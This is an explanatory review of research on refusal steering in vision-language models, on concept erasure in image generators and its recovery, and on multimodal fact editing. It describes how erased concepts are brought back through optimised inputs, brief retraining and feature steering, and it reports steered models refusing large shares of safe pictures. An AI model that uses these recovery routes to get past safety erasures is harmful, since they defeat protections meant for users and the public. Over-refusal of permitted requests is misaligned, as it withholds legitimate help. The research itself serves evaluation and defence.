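This steering rule amplifies any existing component along r̂. At most layers, the steered models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the direction found in text did carry over to images. But they also refused many safe pictures, including 96.4% of them when Gemma-3-4B was steered at layer 10.

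This happened because safe and unsafe pictures both had large positive projections onto r̂. An example with invented numbers shows the problem and the correction.

| Picture | Projection | Change from simple steering (α = 1) | Projection after subtracting 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.0 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | 2.6 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| Unsafe | 3.7 | +3.7 | +0.7 |

Simple steering moves all three towards refusal because all three projections are positive. The sign separates the safe picture from the unsafe one only after the neutral value is subtracted.

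### How MARS works

D'Incà and colleagues built a method called MARS on this correction. They estimated the neutral value, a vector μ, by running 128 randomly coloured images through the model and averaging the activations. The model processes these as images, but they show nothing, so nobody has to collect or label harmful photographs. Eight images worked nearly as well as 128.

MARS then steers in one direction only:

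s = max(0, (h − μ)·r̂) r̂

A picture with a negative centred projection, such as the safe one above, gets no steering. For the others, MARS sets the size of the change to ρ, the distance from h − μ to the nearer of two averages, one for text requests the model answered and one for those it refused (both centred as well). This is meant to keep the activation in a region that ordinary inputs also reach. The steered activation is

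h′ = h + ρ s/‖s‖

Dividing by the length of s discards the size of the centred projection and keeps only its sign. If ρ is 5, the unsafe picture moves 5 units towards refusal, and so does a picture whose centred projection is only 0.1. The sign therefore acts as a yes-or-no classifier, and a safe picture that falls just above the neutral average gets the full change.

MARS chooses one layer per model without using harmful pictures. It scores each layer on whether a second set of prompts gives a similar direction, how well the two averages classify new prompts, and how far harmless prompts lie from the boundary. It then rescales the three scores, adds them, and picks the layer with the highest total. This was layer 26 in Gemma-3-4B and between 22 and 25 in the other models. During generation, MARS steers only the first token of the answer.

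### What MARS gained and what it cost

D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with three other methods. SASA trains a classifier on multimodal safety data and replaces unsafe answers with a fixed refusal. ECSO prompts the model to check its own answer, and AdaSteer is a steering method designed for text. The table shows the share of pictures refused in the captioning test and accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. Without any defence, the models refused at most 0.5% of safe pictures.

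| Model | Unsafe refused: no defence | MARS | SASA | Safe refused: MARS | SASA | MMMU: no defence | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.3% | 71.1% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 64.2% | 7.3% | 15.2% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 60.2% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 20.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
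| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 65.1% | 0.6% | 13.7% | 50.8% | 38.2% |

ECSO raised refusal of unsafe pictures to 37.0% in Molmo2, but every other gain from ECSO or AdaSteer was under 5 percentage points. MARS improved refusal in all five models, though Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points on MMMU. The team attributes this loss to unnecessary refusals. The captioning test alone would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen3.5 refused hardly any safe pictures in it.

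Centering accounts for much of the success. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. Steering every layer instead of one made Gemma-3 and Molmo2 refuse fewer than 1% of unsafe pictures. Dropping the one-sided rule barely changed refusal rates but lowered accuracy on a harder version of MMMU by up to 2.2 points.

The gains were uneven on video. Refusal of unsafe videos rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. On a benchmark of deliberate attempts to get around refusal, InternVL3.5's refusal rate rose from 16.7% to 88.3%. The share of its answers that a separate safety classifier rated safe rose much less, from 62.6% to 79.8%, so counting refusals overstates how much safer the answers became. The experiments lack a control with a random direction of the same size, which would show how much of the effect is specific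 to r̂.

### Do pictures lean towards refusal or away from it?

An earlier study appears to contradict MARS. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations for the same request with a picture and with a caption in its place. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the activations with pictures were closer to those for safe text. Probes trained on text misclassified about 70% of unsafe requests with pictures, labeling them safe. The models complied more often when the shift toward safe text was larger. Their method, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction.

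Part of the disagreement may come from the reference point. The raw projections in MARS are measured from zero, while Zou and colleagues measure the change from matching text. Suppose text requests that the model answers project at 2.0 on average and those it refuses at 6.0, with the boundary halfway between them at 4.0. A harmful request that projects at 6.0 as text and 3.7 as an image still has a positive projection, as in MARS, but it has moved to the "answer" side of the boundary, as Zou and colleagues found.

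The models also differ. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to requests that never mention a picture. They tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which makes 22 settings. The requests included 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones, the refusal threshold is

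c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve. A lower c means that the model refuses more of both kinds. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image raised H from 90.1% to 96.8% and F from 40.0% to 74.1%, which lowered c from −0.52 to −1.25.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. Gemma-3-12B became stricter, consistent with the MARS results on a smaller Gemma-3 model. One version of LLaVA-1.5 became looser, consistent with Zou and colleagues' results, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. Another version of LLaVA-1.5, with different safety training, became stricter, so architecture alone does not determine which way the threshold moves. InternVL3.5 became slightly looser with reasoning off, even though uncentred steering made it refuse most safe pictures. These two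 results are compatible if the measurements have different reference points.

Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Across settings, the effect of a single photograph had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the team could compare them. Much of a picture's effect on refusal comes from its presence rather than its content, which helps explain why centering on meaningless images works.

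Zhang and colleagues also traced where the blank image acts. In most of the models, the image came after the request, so it could not change how the model had processed the request's tokens, yet refusal rates still changed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured the average change the image caused in the model's activations and added it at the last token of text-only prompts. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests, compared with 81 when the image itself was present. Removing the change from prompts with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random directions had no clear effect. The image therefore acts at least partly on the final decision to refuse, though they tested this intervention on only one model.

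### Comparing defences across models

The effect of a picture varies so much that a defence has to work on more than one model. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences and a random control at three layers in each of five models, keeping the size of the activation changes equal. The last column counts the combinations of model and layer in which no other method did better on both refusal and accuracy.

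| Method | Average gain in refusal | Unbeaten in |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average shift caused by ordinary images | 21.9 points | 7 of 15 |
| Subtract a direction computed from refused and answered text | 17.1 points | 2 of 15 |
| Subtract the extra shift caused by images made to evade refusal | 25.9 points | 7 of 15 |
| Tell the model forcefully to ignore the image | 26.7 points | 9 of 15 |
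| Subtract a random direction | −1.0 points | 2 of 15 |

No method was best everywhere. The instruction did well on Qwen2.5-VL, while subtracting the average image shift was the better choice on Pixtral, where it did not measurably reduce accuracy. The random direction appears twice in the last column, which shows that the column partly reflects noise in the accuracy scores. Directions also did not transfer between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activations of the same length, but their image-shift directions were almost perpendicular, and neither direction restored refusal in the other model.

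The text direction and the image shift had a positive cosine similarity in all 15 combinations, averaging 0.35. Yin and colleagues interpret both as pointing from refusal towards answering, which agrees with Zou and colleagues. However, Yin and colleagues tested only prompts that the model refused without a picture, so adding a picture could never increase refusal. They therefore could not have found models that become stricter when a picture is added, as Zhang and colleagues did.

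How refusals were counted mattered even more. The main results and the refusal rates for MARS both identify refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". When another language model judged the answers instead, the average gain from subtracting the image shift fell from 41 points to 8 in the team's dedicated test of that method. The judge counted most answers as refusals even without the defense, including polite deflections with no stock phrase. Subtracting the shift still beat the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

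### Shared safety neurons

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that cause refusal in ten models. They used probes to find candidate neurons that behave differently on harmful requests the model refused and safe requests it answered. They then set each candidate to its average value on safe requests, and kept it if the probability of refusal fell much more than when they did the same to 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one is silenced, they silenced the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice.

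This method identified 48–130 neurons per model with text, but only 0–9 with harmful pictures and a neutral request. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful written requests by 43 points on average, and refusal of harmful pictures with a neutral request by 20 points. Silencing the few neurons found with pictures had no consistent effect on new pictures. So refusal of harmful pictures depends partly on neurons that researchers can find using text alone. This fits the finding by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues that changes to the words and changes to the picture affect the safety verdict through many of the same attention heads.

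Li and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that visual safety is spread over at least 50 directions while text safety needs about five. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions at one layer lowered refusal by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7, so the effect levelled off with most refusals intact. Removing 50 visual directions lowered refusal by 53 points, but removing 50 random directions lowered it by 25.

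Zhang and colleagues reject Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the written request. The choice of requests explains much of the conflict. Li and colleagues used harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which left little room for a picture to increase refusal. Even so, in their data, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6%.

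### Refusing a picture and recognising harm

A model can refuse a request without recognising any harm in it. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked harmless questions that the accompanying picture could not answer. An instruction to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones normally raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 13.2 points when it came before the question. They also found a direction that increased refusal of such questions, but caution that this does not show the model normally uses it to judge whether a question is answerable.

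*Minionese* (2026) describes an experiment on text models that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Most of the image studies measure refusal, and Zhang and colleagues say they make no claim about whether a blank image changes the model's judgement of harm.

The model may also fail to represent the harm in a request that includes a picture. Zou and colleagues trained probes to separate safe from unsafe requests at the last token. The probes were about 90% accurate for text but only 65% accurate for requests with pictures, even when they had been trained on such requests. If a model has not represented the harm by the last token, strengthening the refusal direction cannot add that information.

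To explain how a model recognises harm, researchers would have to trace a dangerous detail from the image tokens, through its combination with the request, to a representation of harm and then to refusal. MARS acts only on the last step. Qwen3.5 still captioned almost half of the unsafe pictures with MARS on. Counting how many of these pictures had negative centred projections would show how often MARS did not steer the model because the activation looked safe, and how often it steered the model without producing a refusal.

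## Does erasing a concept from an image generator remove it?

Developers can usually stop an image generator from drawing a concept when asked for it. But the concept often comes back under other conditions, such as an unusual input, a partly finished picture or a few minutes of retraining. Methods that better prevent its return tend to do more damage to other concepts. It is hard to tell whether the model has kept the concept, because many tests that try to recover it supply some of the missing information.

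### Three methods of erasure

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes how the prompt enters the picture. In cross-attention, one matrix turns each word's vector c into a key, and another turns it into the information that the word supplies. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each of these matrices, W, with a new matrix W′ that minimises

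Σ_erase ‖W′c − Wc*‖² + Σ_keep ‖W′c − Wc‖²

Here c* is the vector of a substitute. To erase Van Gogh's style, c would be "Van Gogh" and c* would be "art", so that the name has the same effect as the generic word. The second sum keeps the outputs for other chosen concepts where they were. The minimum has an exact formula:

W′ = (Σ_erase Wc*cᵀ + Σ_keep Wccᵀ)(Σ_erase ccᵀ + Σ_keep ccᵀ)⁻¹

UCE's edit takes less than a minute and needs no training. Its formula generalises the one in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, so UCE adapts a language-model method to images. It could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of quality, but at 500 artists, a score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1. UCE leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including whatever turns the information from "Van Gogh" into brushstrokes.

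Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the generator to move away from the concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and use its noise predictions, n, to compute

target = n(no prompt) − η[n(concept) − n(no prompt)]

where η sets the strength. This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. If the frozen copy predicts 1.0 for some entry without a prompt and 1.4 with "Van Gogh", the target at η = 1 is 0.6. Training then minimises a squared error, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out as

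‖n′(concept) − target‖²

where n′ is the prediction of the model in training. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. The other, ESD-u, changes everything except those layers. It also removed traces of Van Gogh's style from pictures in the style of other artists, which makes it a better choice for nudity, since nudity can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it.

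SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder and leaves the generator's weights alone. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, score each feature i at each denoising step by

score = mᵢ(with) / Σⱼ mⱼ(with) − mᵢ(without) / Σⱼ mⱼ(without)

where m is a feature's average strength on examples with or without the concept. A horse feature that supplies 4% of the total activation for horses and 0.1% for everything else would score 0.039. While the generator runs, SAeUron changes the strength z of each selected feature, if it is above its usual average, to

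z′ = γ · m(with) · z

Because γ is negative, this reverses the feature instead of switching it off. SAeUron needed only about two features per object. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, its scores for removing the target and keeping everything else averaged 97.9% for styles and 83.7% for objects.

Reversing features can push activations outside their normal range. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found that strong reversal produced severe visual artefacts, while weaker reversal failed to remove the object. They got better results by using the features only to find the patches that showed the object, then copying in activations from other patches of the same picture. This raised the best average score for erasing objects with autoencoders by 3.8 points, to 95.3%.

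### Avoidance or removal?

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between avoidance, where the edit steers generation away from a concept but may leave the model's ability to draw it intact, and removal, where the edit reduces that ability. Ordinary prompts can't show which has happened. A model that avoids Van Gogh's style and a model that has lost it would both respond to a request for a Van Gogh landscape with a normal-looking landscape in some other style.

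To tell them apart, the team erased ten objects, such as churches and parachutes, and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tried to recover each concept in several ways and used classifiers to check whether it appeared in the results. The table covers UCE, both versions of ESD, STEREO and gradient ascent. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back, then retrains the model to resist them. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely.

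| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept found, ordinary prompts | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Concept found, inputs optimised to recover it | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Concept found, extra random noise during generation | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Concept found, picture begun by the original model (5 of 50 steps) | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
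| Concept found, picture begun by the original model (10 of 50 steps) | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy on unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x look like avoidance, and gradient ascent looks most like removal. STEREO is harder to classify because it resisted optimised inputs well but completed the concept from the later starting point in about a fifth of cases. The replacement pictures also fit this classification. As erasure got stronger, gradient ascent tended to settle on one nearby alternative, while ESD produced a wide variety of pictures. Lu and colleagues say the two categories are not absolute.

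The tests differ in how much information about the concept they give the model. An optimised input can carry some, and so can a picture that the original model has begun. By the tenth step, the picture may already contain the outline of a church. (DifFRACT showed that in FLUX.1 the prompt matters most in the first steps.) The outline doesn't guarantee a church, however, since after erasure with gradient ascent the model completed the concept only 3.2% of the time.

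Some of that resistance may come from general damage, because gradient ascent and STEREO also made the model worse at drawing unrelated things. Dividing the completion rate by the accuracy on unrelated concepts roughly corrects for this. The result is 83% for UCE, 40% for STEREO and 6% for gradient ascent, so general damage probably explains only part of the difference.

The noise test is the best evidence that the ability survives in UCE and ESD, because random noise contains no information about churches or Van Gogh. Its rates somewhat overstate recovery, since the team kept the best of several attempts. In a further test, the models filled in a masked part of a picture, and the classifier found the concept in 62–69% of the results for all five methods. This test is less useful because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the parts that the model had not drawn.

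### The cost to other concepts

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 existing methods with its own on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers erased six concepts, including nudity, Van Gogh's style and parachutes. They also measured how well pictures matched 200 ordinary captions unrelated to the erasure.

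| Method | Erased concept absent | Match with ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| UCE | 68.7% | 25.65 |
| ESD | 86.0% | 24.99 |
| STEREO | 96.3% | 24.74 |
| SAeUron | 100.0% | 14.07 |

SAeUron's perfect score is misleading. After the team used it to erase Van Gogh's style, five unrelated objects, such as apples and dogs, were missing from every picture that should have shown them. Cywiński and Deja reported very different results, but they used a version of Stable Diffusion trained specially for their benchmark and tuned the settings for each object, so the method may not transfer well to the ordinary model.

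STEREO appears to do little harm in this table, yet its accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 52.8% in tests by Lu and colleagues. Some of the difference is probably due to the measures, because a picture can match a caption fairly well overall without showing a specific object clearly enough for a classifier. *SuMa* (2025) also reports that STEREO resists recovery but reduces image quality.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why ordinary captions are a weak test of side effects. Most of them describe things only loosely related to the erased concept, so tests that use them miss damage to things with a similar shape or setting. Someone who erases guns, for example, should check whether the model can still draw cameras. In the Van Gogh experiment, ESD left unrelated objects intact, but five other artists' styles were missing from 37.0% of pictures,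 compared with 6.2% before the edit. UCE raised that figure only to 12.8%, but it removed Van Gogh's style from fewer than half of the pictures.

The results also depend on the generator. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Stable Diffusion 3 uses joint attention instead, and an adapted version of UCE barely worked on it. The erased concepts were absent from 35.1% of pictures, compared with 31.4% without the edit. ESD reached 95.8%, but the score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions fell from 25.37 to 21.36.

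### Reversing the edit by retraining

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether a little further training would bring back what ESD and UCE had erased. They tested ten objects and five artistic styles with two kinds of retraining, only one of which used example pictures. The table gives a classifier's average accuracy on the ten objects.

| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | Retrained without examples | Retrained with examples |
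|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In the timed runs, retraining restored one of the objects in less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Results varied a good deal around the averages. After UCE, for example, the classifier still recognised 68.5% of the golf balls, so there was little erasure to reverse.

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress a concept without eliminating it, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that neither edit is hard to undo. Retraining with example pictures can bring a concept back, but it can also teach a generator new subjects, so a concept's return doesn't show that it was there all along. For styles, ESD lowered the average similarity between pictures and descriptions of the style from 0.219 to 0.093. Retraining with examples raised it to 0.666, three times the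 original value, so much of that similarity must have come from the examples.

### Auditing with autoencoder features

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked inside the erased models without retraining them or changing the prompts. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found features that responded less to a concept after erasure. They then added the directions of 30 such features to the erased model's activations, at strengths based on the original model. As a control, they did the same with random features.

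The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 could be tested. In the other 11, the erasure had often failed outright or too few usable examples remained. A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and the difference passed a statistical test. Of the 67 combinations tested, 40 met both criteria. Recovery was common for objects and nudity (26 of 28) and much less common for artistic styles and for copyrighted characters and logos (14 of 39).

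These numbers are probably too high. The team chose where to intervene by two rules and counted a success under either one, while the rules separately gave 22 and 37 recoveries. They also reused some test scenes while developing the method, and they describe the results as exploratory. When they fixed the settings in advance and tested new scenes for cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none of 48 for random features. The effect is real but falls short of their 20-point threshold, and the rate in the main experiment had been 76%. A small pilot on FLUX.1 schnell, with another erasure method, gave 11 of 48 compared with 8 of 48.

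Because the detector could also respond to fragments, such as cat fur without a cat, people judged a sample of the cat pictures. They accepted 10 of 20 as showing a cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

An erased concept may still be in the model even if an audit fails to bring it back. The autoencoder features rarely brought back the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but an ordinary steering vector restored some of their brushwork. Across all the styles, this simpler method succeeded in 37% of pictures, compared with 24% for the autoencoder features.

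### Does a trace prove usable knowledge?

A successful audit doesn't prove that the model retained knowledge of the concept either, because the added directions come from the original model and contain information about the concept. In one control, they could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Shi and colleagues accept that the erased model may be building the concept from these directions, and they leave open how much it had retained.

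A stricter test would run the same recovery methods on a generator that had never learned the concept. If the added directions produced cats only in the erased model, that would be good evidence that the edit had left part of the concept behind. Their success there would mean little if they also produced cats in the generator that had never learned the concept. For retraining, the same comparison would show whether an erased model relearns a concept faster than a new model learns it. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Shi and colleagues include this comparison in their main results.

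Such a reference model takes a lot of computing to train at full scale, and filtering the training data doesn't guarantee a clean one. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. According to Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a standard set of prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. It would be more practical to start with a small generator and an easily recognised object.

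### What certification would require

Recovery tests can show that an erasure failed, but they can't prove that it removed the concept. STEREO resisted most of the tests by Lu and colleagues. A newer test by Li, Liu and colleagues, which used a different set of concepts, recovered the erased concept from STEREO in 59.6% of cases, although a case counted as a success if any of up to 30 pictures showed the concept.

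A mechanistic account could in principle do better by explaining why no input would make the edited model produce the concept. It would have to trace every important way the original model produces the concept, including those that don't depend on its name. For example, editing what "Van Gogh" contributes through cross-attention doesn't block a route that starts from a partly denoised image of swirling brushwork. The account would also have to show that these routes no longer work in the edited model at any denoising step, and that the rest of the model cannot easily replace them.

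Current tools are well short of this. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that a concept may be spread over several features in SAeUron's autoencoder, so silencing the most obvious ones may leave others active. DifFRACT's graphs leave out most of FLUX.1, so a concept's absence from them would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

It is also unclear what complete removal would mean. A generator that can draw fur, whiskers and small four-legged animals can do most of what drawing a cat requires, and removing those abilities would ruin many other pictures. Styles raise the same problem. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect related painters such as Munch. A certificate of removal would therefore have to specify a threshold, for example that recovering the concept takes at least as much data and computing as teaching it to a model that never had it.

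### Hosted services and released weights

Suppression may be enough when a company runs the generator on its own servers. Users can't retrain the model or edit its activations, so most of the recovery tests above don't apply. The company can also filter prompts and pictures, and watch for repeated attempts. For such a service, the rate on ordinary prompts matters a great deal, and STEREO's was 0.0%.

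This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every hosted service. Some users will try unusual prompts, and one of the tests by Li, Liu and colleagues needed no access to the model's internals. It recovered the concept in 23.3% of cases after UCE and 2.9% after STEREO. A service that lets users upload pictures for editing also lets them supply visual information about the concept.

The reply fails for released weights, because anyone who downloads them can change the model. SAeUron offers no protection there, since it leaves the original weights intact and works only if the user chooses to run the autoencoder. UCE and ESD do change the weights, and the 2023 paper that introduced ESD described the edited weights as safe to distribute because users could not circumvent the erasure even with full access. The retraining results have since overturned that claim, because a user can restore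 the concept within minutes, whether it was dormant in the weights or the model learned it again.

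## Can a wrong fact about a picture be corrected inside the model?

Researchers can usually edit a vision-language model to give a new answer about one picture, but making the rest of the model's behaviour fit that answer is much harder. In recent tests, edited models often gave the new name for a person in a photograph but answered further questions as if the photo still showed someone else.

### Two links in one answer

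Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in. To answer "Argentina", the model has to recognise the glacier and then recall its country. If it answers "Chile", it may have mistaken the glacier for Grey Glacier, which is in Chile, or it may have recognised Perito Moreno but associated it with the wrong country.

These errors need different repairs. If the model misidentified the glacier, an edit should connect the picture to Perito Moreno and leave the model's knowledge of both glaciers alone. If the model has the wrong country for the glacier, the edit should also change its answer when the same question is asked without a picture. Training the model to say "Argentina" for this photograph doesn't specify which link to change, and it could teach the model that Grey Glacier is in Argentina.

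A model can answer wrongly even when both links seem sound. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models with questions about things in photographs, counting only the photographs that a model had identified correctly. It compared the answers with those to text versions of the questions, which named the thing shown. Eleven of the 14 did worse with photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly from photographs, compared with 30% from text for the language model it was built on, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% in both formats.

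Their explanation is that some models recognise a pictured object only after the layers that supply facts about it. In text, early MLP blocks supply those facts at the tokens of a name. In three LLaVA-style models, linear probes could not reliably identify the pictured object until the middle to late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes could identify it early, and roughly the same layers mattered for pictures and names.

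To test this, the team gave each LLaVA-style model 100 questions that only its underlying language model had answered correctly. Copying the language model's early MLP outputs for the name into the vision-language model corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions. This comparison somewhat favours the chosen positions, because the team selected them by how much they promoted the language model's answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which lets a model name the object first, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28% to 43% but did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B. A model that fails in this way may have no wrong fact in its weights to correct.

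### Locating a fact and editing it

Locate-then-edit methods trace which layers restore the right answer, then use a formula to change the weights in those layers. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply this approach to vision-language models.

They began with ordinary causal tracing, adding noise to LLaVA's image tokens and to words such as "this building". Restoring clean activations had no clear effect, even ten layers at a time, so they kept the picture unchanged and changed the words instead. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" in "Which city is this building located in?" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture.

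With this method, the MLP blocks in layers 1–4 of LLaVA-7B mattered most, and restoring a single layer could be enough. In the matching language model, given text versions of the questions, layers 4–7 mattered, and the team had to restore at least five layers at once. They concluded that the model retrieves facts about pictures earlier than facts about names.

Venhoff and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When they added noise only to the image tokens of LLaVA-style models, the early layers contributed little, and the important layers were in the middle and later parts of the network, at the last token. The choice of corruption probably explains much of the conflict. Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" puts a wrong name in the question, and restoring the first few layers may work by removing that name before the model retrieves facts about it. If so, the early layers process the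 question's wording but don't necessarily store facts about the building.

The editing method, MultEdit, changes one matrix W, the last one in an MLP block. Let k be the input to W at the last token of "this building", and let z* be an output that makes the correct answer likely, which the researchers find by gradient descent. The new matrix W′ minimises

‖W′k − z*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term asks for the new output and the second keeps the matrix close to the old one. The exact solution is

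W′ = W + (z* − Wk)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

For any other input x, the output changes by (z* − Wk) multiplied by (k·x)/(λ + ‖k‖²). An input perpendicular to k is unaffected and one that closely resembles k gets most of the change, so the edit's side effects depend on how distinctive k is.

On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, editing one early layer raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when the team reworded the questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. These are good results for a formula that runs on an ordinary processor. But the team tested generalisation by rewording the questions, without using other photographs of the same place, and scored only the final answer, so the results can't show which link the edit changed.

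### Entity identity confusion

*Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces EC-Bench, a benchmark built to check the links separately. Each of its 1,545 edits gives a picture a deliberately false identity. One relabels a photograph of the actor Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten.

After this edit, EC-Bench tests the model with the question "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" without the picture. Answering "Joseph Cotten" counts as entity identity confusion. With the picture, the model must choose whether the man is best known for playing Joe Friday (Webb's character) or Holly Martins (Cotten's), which tests whether the old identity persists. Another question, about where the man in the picture died, tests whether the model now applies facts about Cotten. EC-Bench also includes the usual tests with reworded questions, other pictures of the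 same person, and unrelated questions.

The researchers tried six editing methods on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5. MEND and KE train a separate network to predict the weight change, SERAC stores edits in an external memory, and IKE adds the edit and some examples to the prompt.

| Method | New name given for the picture | Confusion in text | Old identity persists | Facts about the new identity | Answers about other pictures unchanged |
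|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 26.1% | 92.2% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tune the last layer | 99.4% | 99.1% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 24.3% |
| Fine-tune the connecting network | 99.9% | 26.1% | 51.2% | 54.6% | 18.8% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 38.8% | 86.8% |
| KE | 99.2% | 96.1% | 92.7% | 38.1% | 16.3% |
| SERAC | 99.6% | 75.4% | 92.2% | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| IKE | 100% | 66.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 14.4% |

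Every method succeeded by the standard measure, shown in the first column of scores. But every method that did not edit the visual side raised confusion in all four models, from 25–32% before the edit to 54–99% after it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises Jack Webb and has learned a shortcut from his name to Cotten's.

Most of the scores measure the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, which is why unedited models don't score zero. When an edit relabels County Tipperary as County Waterford, for example, an unedited model can get credit for "County". In the test for the old identity, the old answer is always option A, so a model that favours A will look as if it has kept the old identity.

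Another possible explanation is that an edited model answers "Joseph Cotten" to any question that begins "Who is the actor", whatever name follows. Asking about a third actor would distinguish this from the shortcut, but EC-Bench has no such question. The broader explanation is plausible for the methods that also changed most answers about other pictures. MEND's results are the best evidence for a specific shortcut, because MEND left most of those answers unchanged and still produced 97.2% confusion.

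Text-only questions never pass through the connecting network, so fine-tuning it could not have changed the confusion score and only appears to solve confusion. The more useful result is that fine-tuning lowered the old identity's score to about chance, but it also changed most answers about other pictures.

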